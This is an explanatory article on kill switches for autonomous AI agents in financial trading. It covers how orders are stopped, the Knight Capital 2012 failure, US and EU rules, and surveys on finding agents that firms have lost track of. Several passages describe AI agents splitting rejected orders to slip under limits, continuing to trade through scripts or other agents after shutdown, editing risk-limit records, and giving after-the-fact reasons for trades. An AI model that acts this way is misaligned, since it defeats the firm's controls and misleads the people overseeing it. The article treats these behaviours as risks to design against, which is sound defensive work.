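# Kill switches for autonomous AI in financial trading

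## What a trading kill switch does, and what changes with an AI agent

A kill switch in financial trading lets a firm, its broker or a trading venue (an exchange or similar market) block a system's new orders and cancel its unexecuted ones. Firms built these controls for trading algorithms, which are programs that decide on or place orders using rules or a fitted model fixed before they run. Some firms are now experimenting with AI agents for the same work. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that plans steps towards a goal and carries them out through software tools, with little or no approval of each step.

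*Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry trade association FIA, describes a kill switch as a control that immediately disables all trading by a participant or group of participants. It typically refuses new orders and cancels waiting ones, but may still allow orders that reduce risk. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the UK has kept in its own law, defines "kill functionality" more narrowly, as a firm's ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all venues. Neither definition covers selling what the system has already bought.

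### The path of an order

Suppose an agent at an investment firm decides to buy 100,000 shares in a company at up to £10.00 each. (The figures here and below are invented.) The agent sends the order to the firm's order management system, the software that records orders and tracks how much of each the market has filled. An order that large could push the price up, so the system splits this "parent" order into twenty "child" orders of 5,000 shares and releases them over the afternoon. The order is easiest to stop at this stage. A trader or risk officer puts the parent order on hold, and the remaining child orders never leave the firm.

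Each child order must then pass the firm's pre-trade controls before it reaches the market. These controls typically cap the size and value of an order, reject prices too far from the current one, and limit the position a system may build up in a day. FIA recommends that the position check count waiting orders as well as holdings, since the market could fill a waiting order at any moment. Checking the size of child orders alone is not enough, because twenty orders of 5,000 shares would each pass a 10,000-share limit but add up to 100,000 shares. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, therefore expects firms to apply volume and value limits to both parent and child orders (*Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, 2026).

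Many firms reach the exchange through a broker, which runs its own checks on the client's orders and can cut the client off. If the client can also operate the exchange's kill switch, FIA recommends that the client not be able to override a stop the broker has imposed.

At the venue, more parties can ask for a stop. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), a venue must be able to suspend a member's access on its own initiative or at the request of any of the following:

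- the member itself;
- a clearing member, meaning a firm that settles trades with the clearing house;
- the clearing house, if its rules provide for this;
- the regulator.

The venue must also be able to cancel the member's waiting orders in certain cases, such as when a technical fault prevents the member from doing so.

A kill switch does not undo trades that the venue has already matched. Once matched, a trade goes to the clearing house, which stands between the buyer and seller and guarantees that each will meet its obligations. The same regulation provides for a venue to cancel completed trades when its own systems malfunction, and exchanges have policies on erroneous trades, but a firm cannot count on either when its agent bought too much.

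FIA suggests that both the trader and the person responsible for risk at the firm be able to operate the switch. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a firm with several trading systems may combine procedures and switches rather than rely on a single button, provided that one decision is enough to immediately withdraw all orders or any subset of them. If an outside vendor runs the algorithm, ESMA's 2026 briefing calls for contracts that let the firm suspend trading without the vendor's consent.

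FIA, an industry body, regards the kill switch as a last resort, and as possibly redundant where the trader, the broker and the exchange all have adequate pre-trade controls. That view depends heavily on what counts as adequate, because a system can lose money steadily through orders that are each well within their limits.

### Five actions that people call "stopping"

When somebody says that a firm "stopped" its trading system, they may mean any of five actions.

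| Action | What it does | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking new orders | Rejects anything further that the system sends | Orders already waiting at the venue; all holdings |
| Cancelling resting orders | Removes orders that wait at the venue unfilled | All holdings; the system's ability to send more orders |
| Closing positions | Sells what the system bought, or buys back what it sold | The loss or gain, now final; the faulty system |
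| Revoking credentials | Withdraws the passwords, keys and tokens that give the system access | Orders that the venue accepted earlier; all holdings |
| Reverting the system | Returns to an earlier version, a simpler system or manual operation | Every order and trade that the faulty version made |

The term "kill switch" often covers both blocking new orders and cancelling existing ones, but a firm should check that its own software does both. Trading Technologies' *MiFID II Guide for the TT Platform*, the manual for a widely sold trading system, lists them as separate functions. A risk administrator can disable trading for the whole company, one user or one account, while traders cancel working orders from the order book.

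Even a kill switch that perfectly blocks new orders and cancels resting ones can leave a firm losing money. In the earlier example of an order for 100,000 shares, suppose a risk officer activates the switch at 2.30 p.m. The agent has already bought 40,000 shares at £10.00, an order for another 20,000 is resting at the exchange at £9.98, and the last 40,000 are still in the order management system. The switch blocks the 40,000 unsent shares and cancels the order for 20,000. Ten minutes later the price has fallen to £9.70. The cancellation has saved the firm the £5,600 it would have lost on those 20,000 shares. But the firm still owns 40,000 shares that cost £400,000 and are now worth £388,000, a loss of £12,000, and each further fall of 10p adds £4,000 to that loss.

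To get out of its position, the firm has to sell, which means sending new orders through a system it has just blocked. FIA's allowance for risk-reducing orders is useful here. But selling in a hurry can increase the loss. Suppose buyers in the market want 10,000 shares at £9.70, 10,000 at £9.65 and 20,000 at £9.55. The firm receives £384,500 and its loss grows to £15,500. Waiting might reduce the loss or make it much larger, so somebody still has to decide whether to sell immediately after the kill switch is used.

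Cancelling orders can also increase risk. If the agent holds shares and has a sell order resting at the exchange to offset them, cancelling everything removes the offset and leaves the exposure. FIA recommends that exchanges make automatic cancellation optional, so that each participant can decide whether it would reduce or increase their risk.

The sequence also matters, because a firm that revokes the agent's credentials first may shut off the login it would have used to cancel the agent's orders. FIA advises exchanges to offer a channel for viewing and cancelling orders that is independent of the trading connection, but adds that a major network failure at the firm may disable that channel too.

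### Kill switches and circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a pause in trading that a venue imposes on all participants when prices move by a set amount, whoever moved them. A kill switch stops one participant because of its conduct or condition, usually after a person decides to use it, while the rest of the market goes on trading. If the shares in the example fell far enough to trigger a circuit breaker, the faulty agent would pause along with everybody else and could start again when the market reopened.

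Venues are meant to use circuit breakers sparingly. FIA regards volatility as a natural result of markets absorbing news and advises exchanges to focus on keeping markets trading. It also wants exchanges to publish their thresholds so that traders can work out in advance when a pause will come. The European Commission requires venues to publish only their policies on managing volatility and lets them keep the exact parameters private.

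The term "circuit breaker" means something different in software engineering than in financial markets. The trade publication TechTarget, writing about kill switches for AI agents in business generally, uses it for an automatic trigger that halts a single agent, for instance when it exceeds a spending limit. In trading, that would be closer to a kill switch.

### What an AI agent changes

Existing rules can apply to AI agents. ESMA treats any computerised set of instructions or rules as an algorithm if it autonomously determines one or more parameters of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. An agent that sets the price therefore counts as an algorithm, even if a person approves the order before it is sent. An agent that only points a trader to an opportunity does not, provided that no algorithm then executes the trade.

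For anyone who has to stop the system, though, an AI agent differs considerably from a conventional model. A conventional model in quantitative finance predicts a price or a return, and other software acts on the prediction. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that repeatedly take in market information, store past experience, reason about what to do, execute trades and adjust to the results. In 80 of the 185 studies it surveys, the systems produced tradable actions that researchers then evaluated in backtests (runs on historical data), simulations, benchmarks or live markets. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, also describes a move from automating one task to automating a workflow, but expects that in the near term most agents will work under supervision and within tight limits.

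An engineer can list in advance nearly everything an order-slicing algorithm will do, but an AI agent chooses its own steps. To cut the firm's exposure to airlines by Friday, an agent might read the news, query a database, write a short program, sell shares or buy options. The pre-trade controls check only the resulting order. The agent may also find new ways around those controls. If a control rejects an order for 20,000 shares, the agent may send four orders for 5,000, without any instruction to evade limits, because smaller orders are an obvious next step. ESMA's guidance already warns firms about human traders who get round a block by slicing an order. The firm has to assume that an agent can do this at machine speed, and set limits on the total size of its orders.

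One older safeguard may work poorly for AI agents. European rules require firms to count how many times a trading strategy has executed and to disable the system after a set number, until a designated staff member turns it back on. This works well for a program stuck in a loop, but an agent that makes a slightly different plan each time might never be counted as repeating a strategy.

Each tool an AI agent can use adds to what a kill switch must cover. An agent may hold one key for the broker's interface, another for a data service and a third for a machine on which it can run code. Revoking the broker key stops the agent from placing orders directly, but it can still trade if it can send instructions to a second agent that has its own broker key.

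The same input may also produce different outputs. Language models commonly generate text by drawing each next word from a set of probabilities, so two runs from the same starting point can end in different trades. Stored memory adds to this variation, because an agent that has traded all morning is no longer in the state its testers left it in. One successful test of how an agent responds to a rejected order is therefore weaker evidence than the same test of a fixed algorithm.

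Finally, an agent can change without anyone rewriting its trading code. The firm may edit the prompt (the agent's standing written instructions), add a tool or move to a newer model, and the company that supplies the model may alter it. ESMA considers it good practice to think about retesting after changes such as retrained components, a replaced outside provider or new kill switch logic. It also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Its examples do not include prompts, but a prompt edit that alters how the agent sets price or quantity would seem to count as a change to its decision rules. Reverting is also harder, because restoring last month's model does little good if the fault lies in the prompt or in notes the agent has since saved to memory.

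### Ending the model's process

An AI agent's trading can largely continue after an engineer takes the intuitive step of shutting down the program that runs the model. Before the shutdown, the agent in the example may have handed the parent order to the order management system, placed resting orders at the exchange, and written a script that sells shares whenever the price drops by 1%. The order management system goes on releasing child orders, and the resting orders stay at the exchange. The script keeps running because it is a separate process, perhaps with its own copy of the credentials, and does not need the model. Some server software also restarts programs that stop unexpectedly, which would bring back the agent itself.

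Exchanges offer a service called cancel-on-disconnect, which tries to cancel a participant's resting orders when its connection drops. According to FIA, the service is optional and works session by session, so orders from the firm's other connections stay live. If the agent sends its orders through a shared gateway at the firm, ending the agent's process does not break the gateway's connection, so the service is not triggered. When orders go through a broker's systems, the broker typically cannot pass the cancellation on, and the firm has to contact the broker to have them cancelled by hand.

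So the stop has to act on the orders and the access, as well as on the model. TechTarget recommends placing the switch in a separate control system outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent cannot alter or ignore it. It also claims, without offering evidence, that an agent able to ignore a kill command will do so. The design advice is sound even without that claim, because a hung or malfunctioning program may also fail to respond to a command. TechTarget also suggests that an agent should lock if it loses contact with the control system. Locking a trading agent is not enough, because if it holds 40,000 shares that are falling in price, a person still has to manage them.

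### What a firm has to do, and what it cannot do alone

To stop its AI agents reliably, a firm has to find them, including those inside vendor software, and know which orders come from each. It has to define abnormal behaviour precisely enough for a person or a program to act on it in time. It also has to rehearse all five actions in the table and name who decides on each. It is still uncertain how many agents firms will have to find, because their use in trading may grow. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks but that this could change quickly, according to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*.

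A firm's own kill switch stops only that firm's orders, so it cannot halt trading across the market. According to Computer Weekly, the Bank is considering whether some control should be able to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty models cause a meltdown. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee has looked at what happens when many agents at different institutions respond to similar information. If many firms used their kill switches in the same minute, each switch might work as designed and still remove buyers that the other firms needed.

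## Knight Capital in 2012 and the rules on stopping orders

On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop one of its systems from sending unwanted orders, and lost over $460 million. The system was a conventional trading algorithm without AI. The case is still relevant to AI agents because much of what went wrong was outside the algorithm, in how Knight installed software, handled warnings and decided when to disconnect. The main public account is the 2013 settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

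### The old code on Knight's servers

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. Its order router, SMARS, took parent orders from other parts of the firm and sent child orders to exchanges and other venues.

SMARS once had a function called Power Peg. It counted the shares as the market filled child orders, and stopped sending new ones once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to an earlier point in the SMARS software and did not retest Power Peg. The move disabled the count, so if anything switched Power Peg on again, it would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

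In 2012 Knight wrote new SMARS code so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no field on each order, that had formerly switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old Power Peg code at the same time, so that a "yes" would call the new function instead.

Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers that ran SMARS. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed. The same flag now started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

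### The morning of 1 August

The first warning came at about 8.01 a.m., before the market opened at 9.30. Some customers' orders for pre-market trading produced an error, and an internal system began emailing a group of Knight staff. The emails named SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of them before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody used them to diagnose the fault after the opening.

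When the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth sent child orders continuously, regardless of how many had already been filled. Another part of Knight's order handling system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but it did not pass this information to SMARS.

Almost at once, senior staff saw large positions building up in the 33 Account, which temporarily held trades that Knight's systems could not match to a parent order. The account also held positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Their main monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had happened. It sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them already. Heavy trading also slowed PMON and made its reports inaccurate.

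Knight had no supervisory procedures for an incident like this. It left the problem mainly to its technology team, who searched for the cause while SMARS stayed connected to the market. At some point (the SEC gives no time), the team tried to revert to the earlier software by uninstalling the new code from the seven servers where it was working. But customers' orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", and the old Power Peg code was still on those servers, so removing the new code activated Power Peg there too.

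The SEC gives these figures for the whole incident:

- 212 small retail parent orders led to over 4 million executions, in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares;
- Knight ended with a net long position (shares it had bought) of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks;
- it also had a net short position (shares it had sold without owning them and would have to buy back) of about $3.15 billion in 74 stocks;
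- it lost over $460 million on these positions and paid a penalty of $12 million.

Press reports often give the loss as $440 million, which was Knight's own estimate the day after.

Knight's trades also affected other investors, some of whom got worse prices than they otherwise would have, while others got better ones. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

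### Which control would have limited the loss, and when

Knight's positions came to about $6.65 billion, counting purchases and short sales together. Averaged over 45 minutes, Knight added roughly $148 million in positions and lost roughly $10 million each minute. These averages are crude because the SEC did not publish a minute-by-minute record, and the pace was probably slower while only one server was faulty and faster after the failed reversion. The averages still allow a rough comparison of the controls that Knight lacked.

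| Missing control | When it could have acted | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| A second technician checks the installation | From 27 July | No loss |
| Monitoring staff receive the error emails as alerts | 8.01 a.m. | No loss, if they fixed or disconnected the server within 89 minutes |
| SMARS compares the orders it sends with the orders it receives | Within seconds of the first surplus order | A very small loss |
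| A position limit automatically blocks new orders | Within about a second for a $2 million limit; after about three and a half minutes for a $500 million limit | A loss of perhaps $35 million at the higher limit |
| A written rule says when to disconnect | 9.35 a.m., if staff needed five minutes | A loss of perhaps $50 million |
| A rule against changing code while the router is live | The time of the reversion, which is unknown | No spread to the other seven servers |

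Knight had set the $2 million limit for the 33 Account but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The $500 million limit and the five minutes are hypothetical. The loss would not have stopped exactly at the amounts in the table, because Knight would still have had to close its positions.

The SEC concluded that either a simple double-check of the installation or including the emails in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the event. But a firm cannot count on catching every error in advance, so the lack of an automatic position limit matters more for a kill switch. Such a limit would have worked without anyone understanding the fault. Knight's staff spent their time looking for a cause when they first needed to stop the orders.

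Knight had controls against erroneous orders in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that executed customers' orders internally, but all of them came before SMARS, where the surplus orders began. Knight also had a 9.5% limit on how far an order's price could stray from the best price in the market, but the limit did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction, as the 212 orders were. A firm with an AI agent therefore needs a check after the last component that can create or split an order, wherever the agent sits.

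Knight could have built such a stop, since one of its trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies when losses passed a limit. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when it used test data for a weekend disaster recovery exercise and one desk mistakenly kept using that data to produce live price quotes on Monday morning. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed that one system and added a line to a checklist, but did not consider whether it could stop erroneous orders from any system for any reason. The incident also shows that testing emergency arrangements can cause losses.

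### The US market access rule

Knight had broken an existing rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule. It covers brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system (a private venue that matches orders), including those that let customers trade through their connection.

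The rule does not mention a kill switch. It requires controls that stop bad orders before they reach the market, which achieves part of the same purpose automatically. A broker must have controls "reasonably designed" to do the following:

- prevent orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds, added up for each customer and for the broker itself;
- prevent erroneous orders, by rejecting those that exceed price or size limits, individually or over a short period, or that look like duplicates;
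- ensure compliance with the regulatory requirements that apply to market access.

The broker must also keep a written description of its controls and review their effectiveness at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

Knight met none of these requirements. In its first assessment under the rule, the compliance department mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Because of a drafting error, the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied, but even a correct certificate would have rested on the same inadequate review. According to the SEC (2013), the case was its first enforcement action under the rule.

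The rule requires these controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", meaning that the broker, and not its customer, must be able to set and change them. If a hedge fund sends orders to an exchange through its broker's connection, the fund may run its own checks, but the broker cannot rely on them in place of its own or let the fund raise the broker's limits. The broker may buy its risk software from a company that is independent of the customer, provided the broker alone decides the settings.

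There is a narrow exception for some regulatory checks, but not for the financial limits. According to *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*, from the legal publisher JD Supra, a broker may hand control of specific regulatory checks, by contract, to a customer that is itself a broker-dealer, provided the customer is better placed to carry them out and is not trading for its own account. These are the views of SEC staff, and the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) states that the Commission has neither approved nor disapproved them.

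### The European rules

EU Regulation 2017/589, which practitioners call RTS 6, has applied since January 2018 and goes into more operational detail than the US rule. Article 12, which defines kill functionality, also requires a firm to be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order it has sent. The European Commission explains in the preamble that a firm cannot withdraw orders effectively without this knowledge. Knight's staff had a similar problem, because they could not tell where the positions in a mixed account came from.

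Unlike Article 12, Article 14 requires a firm's business continuity plan to include a policy on when to use the kill functionality, arrangements for shutting down an algorithm or system, and another way to manage the remaining orders and positions. The firm must be able to shut the system down without causing disorderly trading, and must test the plan every year. Writing and rehearsing such a plan is a large task even for a single agent. Under Article 2, compliance staff must at all times have access to the kill functionality or be able to reach the people who do.

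Article 15 sets out the pre-trade controls. A firm must have price collars, which block or cancel orders outside set price ranges, as well as maximum order values, maximum order volumes and a cap on the number of messages sent to a venue. It must immediately count every order it sends towards these limits. Knight's position limits for its trading groups ignored outstanding orders, so they would not have met this requirement. Each firm chooses the values of its own limits, and Citigroup ran into difficulty with its choices in 2022. A firm may submit an order that its controls have blocked only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk function must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it.

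Article 16 requires both the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk function to monitor trading in real time, and the system must produce an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. At Knight's average pace, five seconds was enough for about 7,400 executions and $12 million of new positions. An alert within five seconds would still have been a great improvement on PMON, which sent none. After an alert, the firm must act "as soon as possible", but the regulation sets no specific time limit.

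Article 10 requires a firm to run annual stress tests at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume it handled in the previous six months. The tests must show that the firm's systems, controls and procedures, including the kill functionality, can withstand the load. They can reveal a cancellation tool that fails in heavy traffic, but they mainly test capacity. Knight's faulty servers sent millions of orders without difficulty, so SMARS might have passed a volume test with Power Peg still installed.

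The annual self-assessment in Article 9 is broader, covering the firm's algorithms, governance, continuity plan and overall compliance. The risk function writes a validation report, internal audit checks it if the firm has an internal audit function, and senior management approves it. The firm must fix any deficiencies. ESMA expects firms to go through RTS 6 article by article and state whether they comply with each one. This makes it harder to repeat Knight's mistake of listing controls without asking which were missing.

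### How UK firms apply the rules

In August 2025 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, which examined how ten principal trading firms were applying the UK version of RTS 6. These firms trade with their own money, and the sample included large, medium and small ones. The FCA read each firm's latest self-assessment and supporting documents, then requested further data and held meetings.

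The results were mostly favourable. All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls, and many ran these on an internal server so that orders that breached them could not leave the firm. Most kept complete inventories of their algorithms, and the better ones recorded what each algorithm was meant to do, who owned it, who could operate it and where it traded. Firms also released new algorithms cautiously, some starting with small pilot trades that staff examined closely.

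The weaknesses are more relevant to AI agents. Some inventories did not name the people approved to operate an algorithm. Some firms had not clearly defined a material change, and some had not settled who was responsible for particular pre-trade and post-trade controls. Firms that used algorithms from outside suppliers relied on the supplier's simulation tests, and some did not understand well how the supplier had developed the algorithm. A firm whose agent runs on another company's language model would be in a similar position, and would probably know even less about how the supplier had built and tested the model.

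The FCA gave each firm individual feedback. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA's reply to a freedom of information request, confirms that it also used attestations with two of the firms. An attestation is a firm's formal statement of compliance or remedial action. The review's published findings do not discuss kill functionality or AI, and ten firms are too few to support many conclusions about the industry as a whole.

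### Applying the rules to an AI agent

Many of these rules work unchanged on an AI agent because they apply to orders, not to the method that produced them. If an agent's saved notes wrongly show an order as unfilled and the agent sends it again, a control against duplicates will catch the second order, just as it would have caught Power Peg's. Price collars, message limits and capital thresholds also work regardless of how the agent reasoned.

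Direct and exclusive control by the broker is particularly helpful. A hedge fund that is not a broker-dealer does not have to comply with Rule 15c3-5, but its agent's orders reach the exchange through a broker that does. Neither the fund nor its agent can change the broker's limits, even if the agent has full access to the fund's own systems. RTS 6 has a close equivalent in Article 20, which requires a firm that gives clients electronic access to a venue to apply its own controls to their orders and to be the only one able to modify those controls.

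Article 8 of RTS 6 is also well suited to agents. Before deploying an algorithm, a firm must limit the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions and the number of venues it uses. Even if a firm cannot predict an agent's plan, it can confine the agent to, for example, shares in 20 companies, two exchanges and £1 million of positions.

The testing duties fit AI agents less well. Article 5 requires a firm's testing methods to ensure that an algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner". Because an agent's responses can vary between runs, a firm can show only that unintended behaviour was rare in the cases it tried. A defender of the existing rules could fairly reply that no firm has ever been able to test every state of a complex trading system, which is why the regulation also requires limits and monitoring. But a firm has to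 depend more on those controls when its tests can establish less.

The trading rules largely don't cover tool use. An agent that can send messages as well as orders might ask a dealer at a bank for a bond price and agree the trade in a chat window. If the firm's pre-trade controls are only at the gateway to the exchange, they can't check the trade until somebody records it. The agent might also edit a spreadsheet of risk limits that another desk relies on, which is not a trade at all. Article 18 helps somewhat, because it requires firms to manage access to their systems and to identify and monitor all "persons" with critical access rights. But an agent is not a person, so a firm could comply by listing the employee who set up the agent's login and still have no record of what the agent can do with it.

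Article 11 requires a review before any proposed material change to the live trading environment, and Article 5 requires records of when a material software change happened, who made it, who approved it and what it was. These duties work when the firm decides on the change. But if an outside supplier alters a model without renaming it, nobody at the firm has proposed a change, and the firm may be unable to record any of those details. Under Article 4, the firm is still fully responsible for software it buys or outsources. In practice, it would need a contract that fixes the model version or guarantees notice of changes, and its own regular tests in case the supplier does not give notice.

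Kill functionality under Article 12 does not recall anything the agent has sent other than orders, such as a payment instruction, an email to a client or a task for another agent. A firm could choose to cover these in its shutdown arrangements under Article 14, but that article refers to trading algorithms, orders and positions, and a firm could meet its wording without considering anything else the agent does.

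Even attribution becomes less certain when several programs contribute to an order. Suppose one agent researches shares, a second decides how many to buy, and a conventional algorithm splits the order. If the firm records only the algorithm as responsible, it can cancel the orders, but the second agent will keep producing new ones.

### Guidance that mentions AI

Regulators have begun to address AI in trading, though mostly by pointing to existing duties. ESMA (2026) describes its February briefing on algorithmic trading as non-binding. The law firm Macfarlanes writes in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* that neither RTS 6 nor MiFID II, the EU directive behind it, explicitly refers to AI.

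In the briefing, ESMA nonetheless asks national regulators to look at how firms take account of AI in the annual self-assessment under Article 9. Article 2 requires compliance staff to have a general understanding of the firm's algorithms. ESMA concludes from this that the algorithms should be explainable, and that a firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. This will be difficult with a language model, because it can write a plausible reason for a trade that may not be what led to it.

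In the United States, a footnote in the revised guidance on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI models, which it describes as "novel and rapidly evolving". Model risk is the risk of loss when a bank relies on a flawed model or misuses one. The Federal Reserve issued the guidance, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), on 17 April 2026 jointly with two other bank regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. It replaced guidance from 2011 (SR 11-7). Both the law firm Davis Polk and American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* quote from the footnote.

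Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post from a software vendor, notes that under the next sentence of the footnote, a bank's own risk management should still determine suitable controls for tools outside the guidance. The guidance itself would cover a statistical model that forecasts bond prices but not a language-model agent that trades on the forecast. According to Davis Polk, the regulators have promised to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including agentic AI, "in the near future". Separately, a broker-dealer that belongs to a banking group must still comply with Rule 15c3-5 when an agent produces the orders.

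The EU's AI Act requires something much closer to a kill switch. Under its Article 14 (unrelated to Article 14 of RTS 6), the people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This requirement does not currently cover trading systems because, as ESMA notes, AI-based algorithmic trading is not on the list of high-risk uses. A trading system that interacts directly with members of the public may have to meet the Act's transparency duties, but those do not include a way to stop the system.

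The list of high-risk uses can be reviewed every year, so trading could be added later. Regulators would then have to decide what counts as a safe state for an agent that has stopped trading but still holds a large position in a falling market.

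## Finding the agents: the 2026 UK survey and international guidance

A firm cannot apply any of these rules to an agent it does not know it has. A kill switch acts on something the firm has identified beforehand, such as a user, an account or a connection to the exchange. If an unlisted agent is trading through an employee's login, staff may switch off every agent on their list and still see orders coming in. They can block the whole desk, but that also blocks the traders who need to sell what the agent bought.

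### How firms lose track of agents

Vendors add some agents to software the firm already uses. Compliance staff may approve a trading system that has no AI, and the vendor may later release an update with an assistant that chooses when to send each order. Because nobody at the firm installed anything new, the update may not get the review that a new algorithm would. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), a legal commentary on guidance the FCA published on 19 October, advises firms to map their exposure to AI through outside service providers as well as their own use of it. A firm whose contract guarantees notice of new features still needs someone to read the notices.

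Individual desks also build their own tools. A trader who can write a little code, or who asks a language model to write it, can build a simple agent in an afternoon. If the agent runs under the trader's login, the firm's logs will record its actions as the trader's. The firm may have to look for indirect signs, such as a login that is active all night, network traffic to a model provider, or a subscription on an expense claim.

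Research agents are easy to overlook because they place no orders. An agent may save its forecasts in a database, where a conventional program reads them and trades on them. The research team lists the agent as a research tool and the trading desk lists the program as an algorithm, but neither list shows that the program uses the agent's forecasts.

Asking each team to declare its agents will therefore miss some of them. A firm can also work backwards from its orders, starting with every connection through which an order can leave. For each connection, it finds the people and programs that can send something to it, and then whatever supplies those programs with data or instructions.

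### The survey of UK firms

On 26 October 2026 the Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of AI in UK financial services. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), a law firm's summary, 196 firms responded and 86% of them used AI. Most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey. Of these, 80% (about 84 firms) had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2% (about two firms) reported agents with broad autonomy.

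Another law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), reports that firms were willing to use agents for internal productivity, coding and communication with customers, but were reluctant to let them approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or initiate payments. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% of the 105 firms (at most ten) expected agents to do these last three things.

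Readers can therefore infer very little about autonomous trading from the 80% figure. It counts firms, so a bank with one coding agent counts the same as one with hundreds of agents across its trading floor.

The figure is also not an estimate for the whole industry. The survey was voluntary (Burges Salmon, 2026), and firms that use a lot of AI may have been more willing to complete the long version. If none of the other 91 respondents had any agents, the share among all 196 would be about 43%. Agents are clearly common among the firms that replied, but it is uncertain how common they are elsewhere.

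Comparisons with the previous survey are also unreliable because, as Legal 500 cautions, both the respondents and the scope of the questions changed. Lewis Silkin describes the increase in AI use from 75% of respondents in 2024 to 86% in 2026 as rapid growth. The 2024 survey covered 118 firms, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, so some of the increase may reflect which firms answered. The figures for generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) also measure different things. Generative AI made up 56% of reported AI systems in 2026, while foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most of it, made up 17% of reported use cases in 2024, and one system can serve several use cases.

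The survey's findings on third-party suppliers matter more for anyone compiling a list of agents. Third-party systems made up 39% of all reported AI systems and 53% of those that firms considered highly material. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did so for third-party systems. For highly material third-party systems, 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts. These firms may not learn that a vendor has added an agent to a product until the vendor tells them.

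Firms also reported stronger controls before deployment than after it. An inventory that staff fill in at approval and never check again will gradually become wrong.

### What the Cambridge figure counts

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) gives a lower figure for the use of agents, 52%, based on a worldwide survey. According to CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, this consists of 23% of respondents that were "scaling or transforming" their use of agents and 29% that were running pilots.

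Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the web page for the study, uses "deployment" to mean the scaling and transforming stages. The closest match to the UK's 80% is therefore 23%, so the gap between the surveys is much wider than it first appears. Some of the gap is probably due to who answered, since the Cambridge survey included firms in emerging markets and 53% of its industry respondents spent less than $100,000 a year on AI. The UK survey also came out six months later, in a year when firms were adopting agents quickly.

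The Cambridge figure does not measure autonomous trading either. Four of the five most common uses of AI in the study were back-office functions, and process automation was the most common.

### The Financial Stability Board's guidance

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities but cannot make binding rules. It published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) for consultation on 10 June and the final version on 15 October. Both versions contain 12 voluntary practices for financial firms, four on governance across the organisation and eight on managing AI from selection to everyday use.

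The third practice is the most relevant to an inventory. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) summarises it as building AI risks into firms' existing risk management, with suitable documentation, assessments and records of AI use. *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, draws a more specific recommendation from the June draft, advising firms to maintain one centralised AI inventory. A single inventory is much better for a kill switch than separate lists, because staff can see when one team's agent feeds another team's algorithm.

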